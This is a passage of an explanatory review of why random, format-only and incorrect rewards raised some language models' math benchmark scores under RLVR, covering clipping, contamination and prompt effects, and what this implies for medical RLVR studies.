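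A coin toss beat the format-only reward, even though the format-only reward teaches the model to box its answers. This is probably because the format-only reward stops teaching the model anything once all 16 rollouts contain a box and so get the same reward. A coin toss keeps giving rollouts different rewards throughout training, so the model keeps changing.

Shao and colleagues gave each rollout a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a random reward, and each setting eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the groups of rollouts contain any reward. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, as expected from the GRPO formula.

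### Other models and a newer test

The same rewards raised scores much less in other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with incorrect labels and format-only rewards, though less reliably with random rewards. The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers. Llama models often stayed level or got worse with spurious rewards.

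Liu, Wang and colleagues trained AlphaMed from one of those Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random rewards did not help that model in mathematics, so the same effect is a little less likely to explain AlphaMed's gains. The concern is more serious for Med-RLVR and the smaller Fleming-R1, which started from Qwen2.5 models. But a model's response to random rewards depends on how it already answers a particular kind of question, and it may answer medical questions differently from mathematical ones.

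Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 30 problems from each year. On the 2024 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 15.3 points, rewarding format alone raised it by 10.3, and random and incorrect rewards each raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data was collected, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

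One would expect this pattern if spurious rewards mainly help a model recall old problems. But with only thirty problems, a 10-point gain amounts to about three of them, even if averaging over eight attempts makes the score less noisy.

### Answers written as code

To see what the training had changed, Shao and colleagues read the model's responses. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it also wrote out what it expected the program to print. The team calls this code reasoning. It worked surprisingly well, with 60.9% of those answers correct, against 28.0% of the answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

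Training made the model use code in its answers more often. With most rewards, the share of answers containing code reached about 90% within 15 steps. It rose more slowly with random rewards, to 95.6%. When training rewarded correct answers, code became more common at first, then less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. Two training runs can therefore end with similar scores after changing the model in different ways.

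By a simple estimate, the switch to code accounts for roughly half of the gain from random rewards. If the model wrote code in 95.6% of its answers, and its accuracy with code and its accuracy without code both stayed the same, its score would rise 10 points, from 49.4% to about 59.5%. Shao and colleagues measured the effect question by question and found that questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement, averaged over the different rewards.

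A correlation between code and accuracy doesn't show that code caused the gain, so the team induced code reasoning directly by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Code reasoning helps only models that are good at it, and the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%.

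Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any response containing Python. Format-only rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if code had caused the gain. But incorrect labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and they present it as a case study. Training also encouraged the model to repeat itself less.

### A low starting score

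Changing the prompt, without any training, also produced much of the gain. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that one such prompt improved the score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the coin-toss reward did.

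Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* among the seven papers whose starting scores they questioned. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping that marks where a user's message begins and ends, greatly lowered the base model's score, presumably because the model had never trained on text in that form. Reinforcement learning mostly brought the model back to what it could already do without the template.

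That is the format explanation from the earlier discussion of fair baselines. It probably accounts for a large part of the 21.4 points, but Wu and colleagues still had to explain why random rewards improved Qwen and eventually harmed Llama.

### How a coin toss can train a model

GRPO compares rollouts with one another, moving the model toward rewarded answers and away from unrewarded ones just as strongly. If rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, then most of the unrewarded answers are correct too. The gains therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be correct.

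Suppose 10 of the 16 rollouts for a question use Python. On average, five of them win the toss and five lose. The five winners make Python more likely and the five losers make it less likely, so the effects cancel. In symbols, the reward is independent of the response, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the expected advantage of each rollout is zero. Without clipping, the expected update is therefore

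$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\,\nabla\rho\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\rho\big] = 0$$

Here ρ is the probability the current model assigns to a token, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when it generated the rollout. The gradient ∇ρ is the change to the model's parameters that would raise this ratio fastest.

Random rewards can change the model even when the expected update is zero. In one group, seven Python rollouts may be rewarded and three not, which shifts the model slightly towards Python. Over many steps, these shifts form a random walk that can end at a better or worse score.

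Clipping can give this walk a direction. It matters because training makes several updates from each batch of rollouts before the model generates new ones. In Shao and colleagues' setup, the model generated 1,024 rollouts (16 for each of 64 questions) and was then updated eight times, using 128 rollouts each time. After the first update, the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts, so ρ could differ from 1.

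GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one such round. With the usual setting of 0.2, it stops pushing the probability up once ρ is above 1.2 and stops pushing it down once ρ is below 0.8. Under random rewards, the average effect on a token depends on where its ρ lies relative to these limits.

| Current ratio ρ | Rollout won the toss | Rollout lost the toss | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
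| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

On average, then, clipping pushes a token's probability back towards its old value if it has moved too far, but it affects common and rare tokens differently. A token that started with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token down on average, but it does push it up on average if its probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so after a rise of just over 0.004, clipping pushes it down on average.

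The next round starts from the new probabilities. Common tokens can keep what they gained and rare ones are unlikely to become common, so the model ends up doing more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that included writing Python, which happened to help it reach correct answers. One of the OLMo 2 models already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers in words, so strengthening that habit would not help.

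Shao and colleagues tested this account by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. They either switched it off in the code or used one of two changes to the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per set of rollouts. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training, the model wrote code more often, and accuracy rose by about 21 points. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not reliably improve, although some runs improved a lot, depending on the random seed.

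In their paper's June 2025 abstract, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 version, they gave clipping bias as the explanation, which another group had already challenged.

### The dispute over clipping

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*) repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same training questions and nearly all the same settings. They ran it several times with clipping and several times without. Contrary to the original results, accuracy on MATH-500 could fall with clipping and often rose without it.

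They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. From figures like this, they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping was too weak to provide a useful signal.

The calculation is less convincing than the repeated runs. It compares the typical sizes of the two parts but ignores their direction. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, so a much smaller push that always points the same way could still matter after hundreds of steps. If clipping caused the gains, they should have disappeared in the repeated runs without clipping, but they did not.

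Chen and colleagues find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. During random-reward training, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so the gains can't come from making the model more predictable. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME exams, accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

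Their own explanation is that strong models benefit and weak ones do not. Suppose *n* of the *G* rollouts for a question are correct. Correct rewards would give those rollouts a combined lead, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Random rewards erase, on average, the lead that correct answers would get from accurate rewards. Chen and colleagues call this loss damage. With 16 rollouts, the damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. A model that is usually right therefore loses less when rewards are random, and its training is steadier.

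This can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why any model improves. When a coin toss decides the reward, correct answers have no advantage on average, however accurate the model is. The formula also gives the same 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct, so by this measure a very weak model is as safe as a very strong one.

The paper's most useful new evidence is that a stronger Llama model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, improved with random rewards. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although its training broke down at around step 150. Gains from spurious rewards are therefore not limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also say that contamination doesn't explain these gains, but they report contamination on MATH-500 in both DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model's base, so this model's improvement can't rule out recall. A smaller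 Qwen model that may also have seen the questions did not improve in the same way, which suggests only that contamination isn't enough by itself to produce the gains.

Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and co-authors, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell's group attributes the reported gains to details of the training algorithm and the evaluation. Because the results vary this much, a single run with random rewards is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

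### Memorized MATH-500 questions

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave several models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether the models continued it word for word. One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

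The table shows the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

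Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen2.5 models, the figure was 2.0%. The completion and answer results are very strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had trained on MATH-500. Some exact completions are possible without memorization, because a short problem may have only one natural ending, but that can't explain the drop in exact completions from 54.6% to zero on newer problems, or the large gap between Qwen and Llama on the same problems.

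The evidence that Qwen was exposed to MATH-500 is far stronger than any available for medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal probed medical questions in a similar way and got hardly any continuations close to the original text, though the finished models they tested may be less likely to continue a text. Qwen's exposure to MATH-500 shows that public test sets can get through whatever filtering Alibaba used, but it does not show that Qwen memorized MedQA.

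Recall can explain a gain of at most m(1 − b). If the 54.6% of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete are a fair stand-in for those whose answers it had stored, recall could explain all 21.4 points only if the model had answered no more than about 61% of them correctly before training. That is quite possible with the chat template, since the model's overall score with it was 49.4%. A better prompt would raise the starting score and leave less for recall to add.

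Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens, but argue that in a memorized problem, the tokens leading to the correct answer are already likely, so random rewards strengthen the memorized solution. As further evidence, they report that the model's responses to MATH-500 changed less during training than its responses to new problems. Shao and colleagues' observation about code also fits this account, since the model may have memorized solutions written in Python.

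### New arithmetic problems

If random rewards raise scores by helping the model recall memorized answers, they should fail on problems that the model can't have seen. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation and tested it on 300 others, then repeated the experiment with ten-step expressions.

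Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The model trained with them did better on average than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. On the five-step problems, some spurious rewards produced small, unstable improvements, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format. These improvements faded on the ten-step problems.

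The result supports the contamination explanation, but the two experiments differ in more than whether the model had seen the problems. The correct reward in the arithmetic test was not simply right or wrong. The answers had many decimal places, so an exact match was rare, and the team gave partial credit according to how close the model's answer *a* was to the true value *b*:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

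where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. This reward contains much more information than a 0 or 1.

Long arithmetic is also a different skill from solving a competition problem. It leaves little choice of method, so random rewards may have no useful habit to strengthen. The results therefore don't rule out Qwen's mathematical ability as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues say they do. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a better comparison. AIME 2025 comes closer to that, and the gains from spurious rewards on it were small but mostly still present.

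### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a checkpoint that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They began with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For an answer of T tokens after a prompt X, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

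Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. As Qwen's training with incorrect labels continued, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the whole text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity remained high.

Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was bypassing its reasoning and retrieving stored answers. The result fits that account well, particularly because incorrect labels never reward the right answer to a training problem. But correct answers could also become more likely if the model shifted to a more successful method of solving problems.

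Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible, layers being the successive steps in which a language model processes text. They copied internal signals from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked where this restored the correct answers. Copying from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, worked better than copying from the attention parts. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it.

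To test this, they put the base model's weights back into the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, and from 88% to 72% on leaked MinervaMath questions. Restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy less, by 6 and 10 points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench questions did not change.

The weak point is that Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would also count questions the model had learned to solve or to answer in the right format. They included MinervaMath because scores on it changed so much, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only about one of its 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. If MinervaMath's questions had not leaked, the affected layers do something other than retrieve memorized answers.

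In the test of restored layers, the base model answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly, although by definition it should have got them wrong. A different prompt or sampling method may explain this. If so, the base model could already answer many of the questions that training seemed to fix, given the right prompt or sampling method.

A later test in the same paper weakened the signals the team had linked to retrieval only when a detector at layer 19 judged that a prompt looked like a memorized question. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. With this intervention, the model lost 19 of its 128 newly correct answers. Those 19 are the best candidates for answers that depend on memory, but they are only 15% of the improvement. The intervention may have been too weak to block the rest.

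Scores on LiveMathBench, the intended uncontaminated control, also improved slightly after training with spurious rewards. They rose whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. This result is especially useful for judging a reported gain because it shows that uninformative rewards slightly raised scores where recall is very unlikely.

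The team found the same signs that Qwen3-8B had memorized mathematics problems. The larger Fleming-R1 also started from a Qwen3 model, but nobody has repeated this analysis on medical questions.

### Correct answers among the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a simpler problem with the result for incorrect labels: when they checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used, many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. Other labels were the correct answer written in a different form, which the checking program had failed to recognize.

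In a first sample of 20 labels, eight (40%) were correct. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the labels with these lists using software, another language model and manual checks. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. The gap between 40% and 16.4% is larger than expected from chance, so some correct labels may have remained, though a final manual check of 100 cases found no errors by the model that judged them.

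Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, 10 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC than a model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model trained with format-only rewards.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, which is fair for the claim that wrong labels work nearly as well as right ones. But the model trained on wrong labels still beat its base model, and Shao and colleagues had already suggested that wrong labels might work like a format reward. Zhu and Kang's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also ten times as high as Shao and colleagues', so their experiment isn't an exact repeat.

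The gains from truly wrong labels were also limited to a model's first attempt. Zhu and Kang measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With more than one attempt, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the base model. It had become better at producing some correct answers but had lost the ability to produce others.

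They also tried what they call random annotations, giving each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer and rewarding any response that matched it. Training on these labels pushed the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. This method differs from Shao and colleagues' random rewards, which give right and wrong answers the same chance of a reward. Random annotations rarely reward any response, and the responses they do reward are almost always wrong. Results from one method are therefore weak evidence about the other.

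Human mistakes can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in BIRD, a set of tasks that require turning questions into database queries, and trained five models on each version. The models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5 to 12 points lower.

None of this touches the random-reward result, because a coin toss ignores the labels altogether.

### What a gain from random rewards proves

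If repeated runs confirm that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, then the model does not need correct labels to improve that much. A paper reporting a 20-point gain for this model on the same benchmark from rewarding correct answers would therefore show very little about what the model learned from those answers. A comparison run with random rewards would reveal this problem, and the summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

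The correct labels may have contributed more than the 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards. That difference would equal their contribution only if training with correct answers had all the effects of training with random rewards, plus some of its own. The code results suggest it did not. Random rewards made the model write more and more Python, whereas with correct answers it eventually wrote less Python and solved more problems in words.

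A gain from random rewards doesn't prove memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500, but it also often solved problems by writing code, and its prompt had lowered its starting score. Random rewards could have improved its score through any of these factors. Distinguishing between them requires other tests, such as giving the base model a better prompt and using new problems. After training with random rewards, the model still improved slightly on LiveMathBench, where it had no memorized answers to recall.

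When random rewards fail to raise scores, as they did with most Llama models, that also does not show that a model learned something new from the correct labels. Training on those labels may instead have strengthened an ability that the model already had and that random rewards were unlikely to strengthen.

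## Wrong, noisy and missing labels in medical training

Searches up to October 2026 found no medical RLVR run, on text or images, that used a random, format-only or deliberately incorrect reward, though they were not exhaustive and may have missed one. There seems to be no equivalent for medical exam questions of the mathematical experiments, which compared five rewards and several model families. It is therefore unclear whether a random reward would have produced part of the gains reported for Med-RLVR, AlphaMed or Fleming-R1.

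The closest medical evidence comes from researchers who corrected a faulty answer key and from others who trained a model on its own most common answer.

### Experiments that come near

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) covers three model families, as a proper control would. It reports GRPO training on MedQA for a Phi-3, a Llama 3.2 and a Qwen2.5 model, with three random seeds each and a reward that combines several signals. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in every configuration. This matters for anyone planning a random-reward run, because if a model's training collapses even with an informative reward, a collapse under a random reward would be weak evidence about the effect of random rewards.

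For image questions, researchers have altered the images but not the reward. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar and Murali, 2026) compared RLVR on text alone with RLVR on images and text, then tested the models with correct, blank and mismatched images. On PathVQA, the text-trained model did better with mismatched images than with the correct ones. On VQA-RAD, both models scored 63%, and the text-trained model kept 81% of its performance when the images were blank. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but the models used the images less.

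*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports no significant gain over Qwen2.5-VL-7B for either of two models trained by reinforcement learning. The one trained with images scored highest when shown no images. But the test was small. A third model, trained by another method, gained 6.7 points with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 12.5, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few points in the other two.

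These results suggest that a model can earn a reward for correct answers to medical image questions without looking at the image. They don't show how much the model would have improved with a reward that didn't depend on the answer.

### Correcting the labels of a calculation test

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and work out one of 55 clinical scores or values. GPT-4 picked the relevant facts out of each note and scripts did the arithmetic, so GPT-4's mistakes ended up in the answer key. In one case, GPT-4 mistook a patient's haemoglobin, 17.1, for his albumin, and the script returned an albumin-corrected anion gap of −2.75. The notes never gave his albumin, so the question can't be answered.

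In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the labels with web search and a code tool. The model attempted each question five times and could reply that the question was unanswerable. The team generally kept a new label only if four of the five runs agreed. By this check, at least 27% of the original test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute.

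Physicians then worked out 50 of the most contested cases themselves. They agreed with the new label in 37 and with the original in 10. The new labels are therefore much better but still imperfect, at least on the hardest cases.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions in the same order, with only the labels differing between them. A tenth of the reward was for a readable answer and the rest was for matching the label. Before training, the model got 28% of the 50 physician-labelled cases right.

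| Test after training | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases labelled by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test questions, graded against the corrected labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedQA, sampling temperature 0.6 | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| MedQA, sampling temperature 1.0 | 78.2% | 78.4% |

The content of the answer key therefore mattered for calculations. The two runs used the same questions, settings and format reward, so these cannot explain the gap. Zhu and Kang found a similar result with corrected database queries.

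The size of the gap is less certain, because 13.5 points on 50 cases is only about seven cases. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which is far too narrow to account for the choice of cases and seems to reflect only how much the scores varied between saved copies of the models. The result on 887 questions is firmer, and its direction held in all nine combinations of settings they tried. But the labels used for grading there came from the same Gemini procedure as the better training labels, so any consistent error by Gemini would favour the model trained on those labels.

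Some of the gap may also come from learning when not to answer. The corrected key marks 66 of the 887 test questions (7.4%) as unanswerable. The original key always gives a value, so a model trained on it earned nothing for declining. If one model declined correctly every time and the other never did, that alone would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points, but the real share is probably smaller. Declining to calculate when data are missing is a useful clinical skill, but MedQA doesn't test it because every question has an option marked correct.

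The original labels were not a spurious reward either, since they agreed with the corrected ones on about two thirds of the 887 questions. The model trained on them still gained 10 points on the 50 contested cases, where the original key was usually wrong. It may have learned how to calculate from questions with correct labels elsewhere in the training set, or it may have learned to give its answer in a readable form. A run with a format-only reward would have helped to separate these two explanations.

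Neither copy had trained on exam questions, so the difference of one point or less between their MedQA scores doesn't show whether label quality matters when training on such questions. It shows that the labels of calculation problems had little effect on an exam about other things. To find out what wrong exam labels do, someone would have to change the answer letters in MedQA's training set and train on the result.

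Wrong labels could well do more damage in multiple-choice questions than in calculations. A model will hardly ever arrive at a wrong label such as an anion gap of −2.75, so its rollouts typically all miss the label and it learns nothing from the question, except perhaps about format. A wrong letter is easy to guess, and each match pushes the model towards the error. But some of MedCalc-Bench's calculation errors are systematic. One of its scripts counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice, and a model could learn to repeat that.

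### Rewards for lucky answers

Even a perfect key rewards some bad reasoning. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a formula for how often a rollout earns a false-positive reward:

$$P(\text{false positive}) = P(\text{wrong reasoning}) \times \left[(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, *s*, is the model's tendency to prefer the correct option despite its flawed reasoning, for instance because the other options are obviously wrong. (Guo and colleagues call these rewards spurious.)

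If a model with wrong reasoning always guesses, λ is 1 and its chance of answering correctly depends only on the number of options. That chance is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

Extra options help less if the model isn't purely guessing. Suppose 40% of rollouts contain wrong reasoning, λ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3. With four options, the false-positive rate is 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.125) = 11% of rollouts. With ten it is 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 8%. The six added options remove only about a quarter of the false positives, because they do nothing about the half that comes from *s*. (In reality, more options might also lower *s*.)

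Guo and colleagues tested both parts of the formula on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects besides health. They reduced the number of options in its ten-option questions, trained two models on each version, and tested them on ten-option questions. They used Qwen2 because they worried that Qwen2.5 was contaminated. In some of the two-option versions, they chose the wrong option based on how often the model itself picked it.

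| Training questions | Chance of a correct guess | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest wrong option | 50% | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random wrong option | 50% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest wrong option | 50% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Four options | 25% | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Ten options | 10% | 58.6% | 50.1% |

With the guessing rate fixed at 50%, the two models scored 3 and 7 points lower after training with an easily dismissed wrong option than with a random one. The strongest wrong option beat a random one by less than a point in both models. These results support the claim that very weak wrong options do harm, but not Guo and colleagues' broader conclusion that strong ones are the key to this kind of training.

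The advantage of ten options over four is also ambiguous, because the test had ten options too. A wider comparison used every version for both training and testing, and models did best when the number of options was the same in both. If cleaner rewards explained the advantage, ten-option training should have done best on every test. Guo and colleagues think a model adapts to the number of options it trains on.

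A model trained on four-option questions may do better on MedQA partly because it has become used to choosing among four options. The same habit could hold it back on MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, whose questions have up to ten options, so a smaller gain on those tests is not by itself evidence that the MedQA gain came from memorized answers.

Guo and colleagues' method for rewriting weak wrong options raised average accuracy across four medical tests, including MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro, by about 3 points in both models.

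### What counts as an incorrect reward

In the mathematical experiments, an incorrect label was one of countless possible wrong answers, but a four-option question has only three. Training can reward those three in more than one way, and the choice of method changes what the model learns.

In this example, a four-option version of the pregnancy question lists ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin. Of eight rollouts, five give nitrofurantoin (the correct answer), two give ceftriaxone and one gives doxycycline. The table shows the GRPO advantage each rollout would receive.

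| What earns a 1 | Nitrofurantoin (five rollouts) | Ceftriaxone (two) | Doxycycline (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Doxycycline, as a wrong key | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Any wrong option | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| A coin toss | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| A readable answer (all eight are) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding any wrong option reverses every number in the first row. This reward contains as much information about the correct answer as the ordinary one, but trains the model to avoid that answer. The model would therefore be expected to score worse afterwards, and the drop would not show whether correct labels had taught it medicine.

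Labelling a single wrong letter as correct is less extreme, but it still gives the model information, because the correct option never earns the reward. Choosing the wrong letter at random for each question pushes the model away from the right answer without pushing it towards any consistent alternative. If the label is always the most tempting wrong option, the model can learn to prefer the second-best treatment, which it may need medical knowledge to identify.

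Another possibility is an answer key that gives each question a letter drawn at random from its four options. About a quarter of the labels would be correct by chance, so this would be a milder test than Zhu and Kang's random numbers, almost none of which were correct. It also differs from rewarding each rollout by coin toss, because the same letter would earn the reward every time the question came up.

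Some options marked wrong may also be defensible answers. Without a clinician's review like the one in Bedi and colleagues' study, a deliberately incorrect medical answer key could include some correct answers, as happened in mathematics.

### Training on the model's own majority answer

Labels can also be missing. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question many times, takes its most common answer as the label, and is rewarded for answers that match it. In mathematics, this kind of reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score almost as much as rewards based on correct answers did.

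Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tried it on medical questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on four tests, including a set of diagnosis questions called DDXPlus, with 32 rollouts per question. They also tried a process reward, in which a second model, Med-PRM, judges each reasoning step. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 answers to each question.

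| Test | Base model | Majority-vote reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 63.6% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| MedQA, four options | 65.4% | 67.6% | 75.6% |
| MedMCQA | 55.6% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| DDXPlus | 69.5% | 76.1% | 85.8% |
| Average | 63.5% | 67.1% | 74.0% |

Fan and colleagues describe the majority-vote runs as a collapse, although average accuracy rose on all four tests. The accuracy of the model's most common answer did not improve, and its answers became much less varied.

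A made-up test of 100 questions shows how this can happen. On 70 questions, the model chooses the correct option in five of every eight attempts. On the other 30, it chooses one particular wrong option in five of every eight attempts and the correct option in two of every eight. Its average accuracy is 0.70 × 0.625 + 0.30 × 0.25, or about 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its average accuracy rises to 70%.

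But the model's most common answer was already correct on 70 questions, so sampling the untrained model repeatedly and taking that answer would have scored 70%. On the other 30 questions, the model was right a quarter of the time before training and is now never right. GRPO pushes the model strongly toward this result. When five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong option and two are correct, the five each get an advantage of +0.77 and the two each get −1.29.

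Fan and colleagues' scores fit this account. After majority-vote training, the average answer and the most common answer were almost equally accurate on three of the four tests (57.3% and 57.2% on MedMCQA, for example), as expected if the model gives the same answer nearly every time. Reinforcement learning with other rewards may have a similar effect. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly increases how often medical image models give answers they could already produce.

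### Why agreement is a poorer guide with four options

Fan and colleagues blame the small number of possible answers. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 12, and eight rollouts give 15, 15, 15, 9, 20, 31, 44 and 12. The majority answer, 15, is wrong. If rollouts are rewarded for matching it, four of the eight rewards are still right, because 9, 20, 31 and 44 are also wrong and correctly receive no reward. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on the 2024 AIME problems. The majority answer was correct only 16.6% of the time, but 71.7% of the rewards based on it were right.

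With four options, different mistakes often lead to the same letter. The wrong majority grows, and more of the mistaken rollouts earn a reward.

To test the explanation, Fan and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics problems (AMC) in two forms, one with a free answer and one with four options. Free-answer accuracy rose steadily, while four-option accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The share of correct rewards was higher than the share of correct majority labels by 24.6 percentage points in the free-answer form and by 0.1 points with four options.

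Since the problems were the same, their difficulty can't explain the contrast. But they were mathematics problems, and nobody appears to have run the matching medical experiment, which would use exam questions with and without their answer options.

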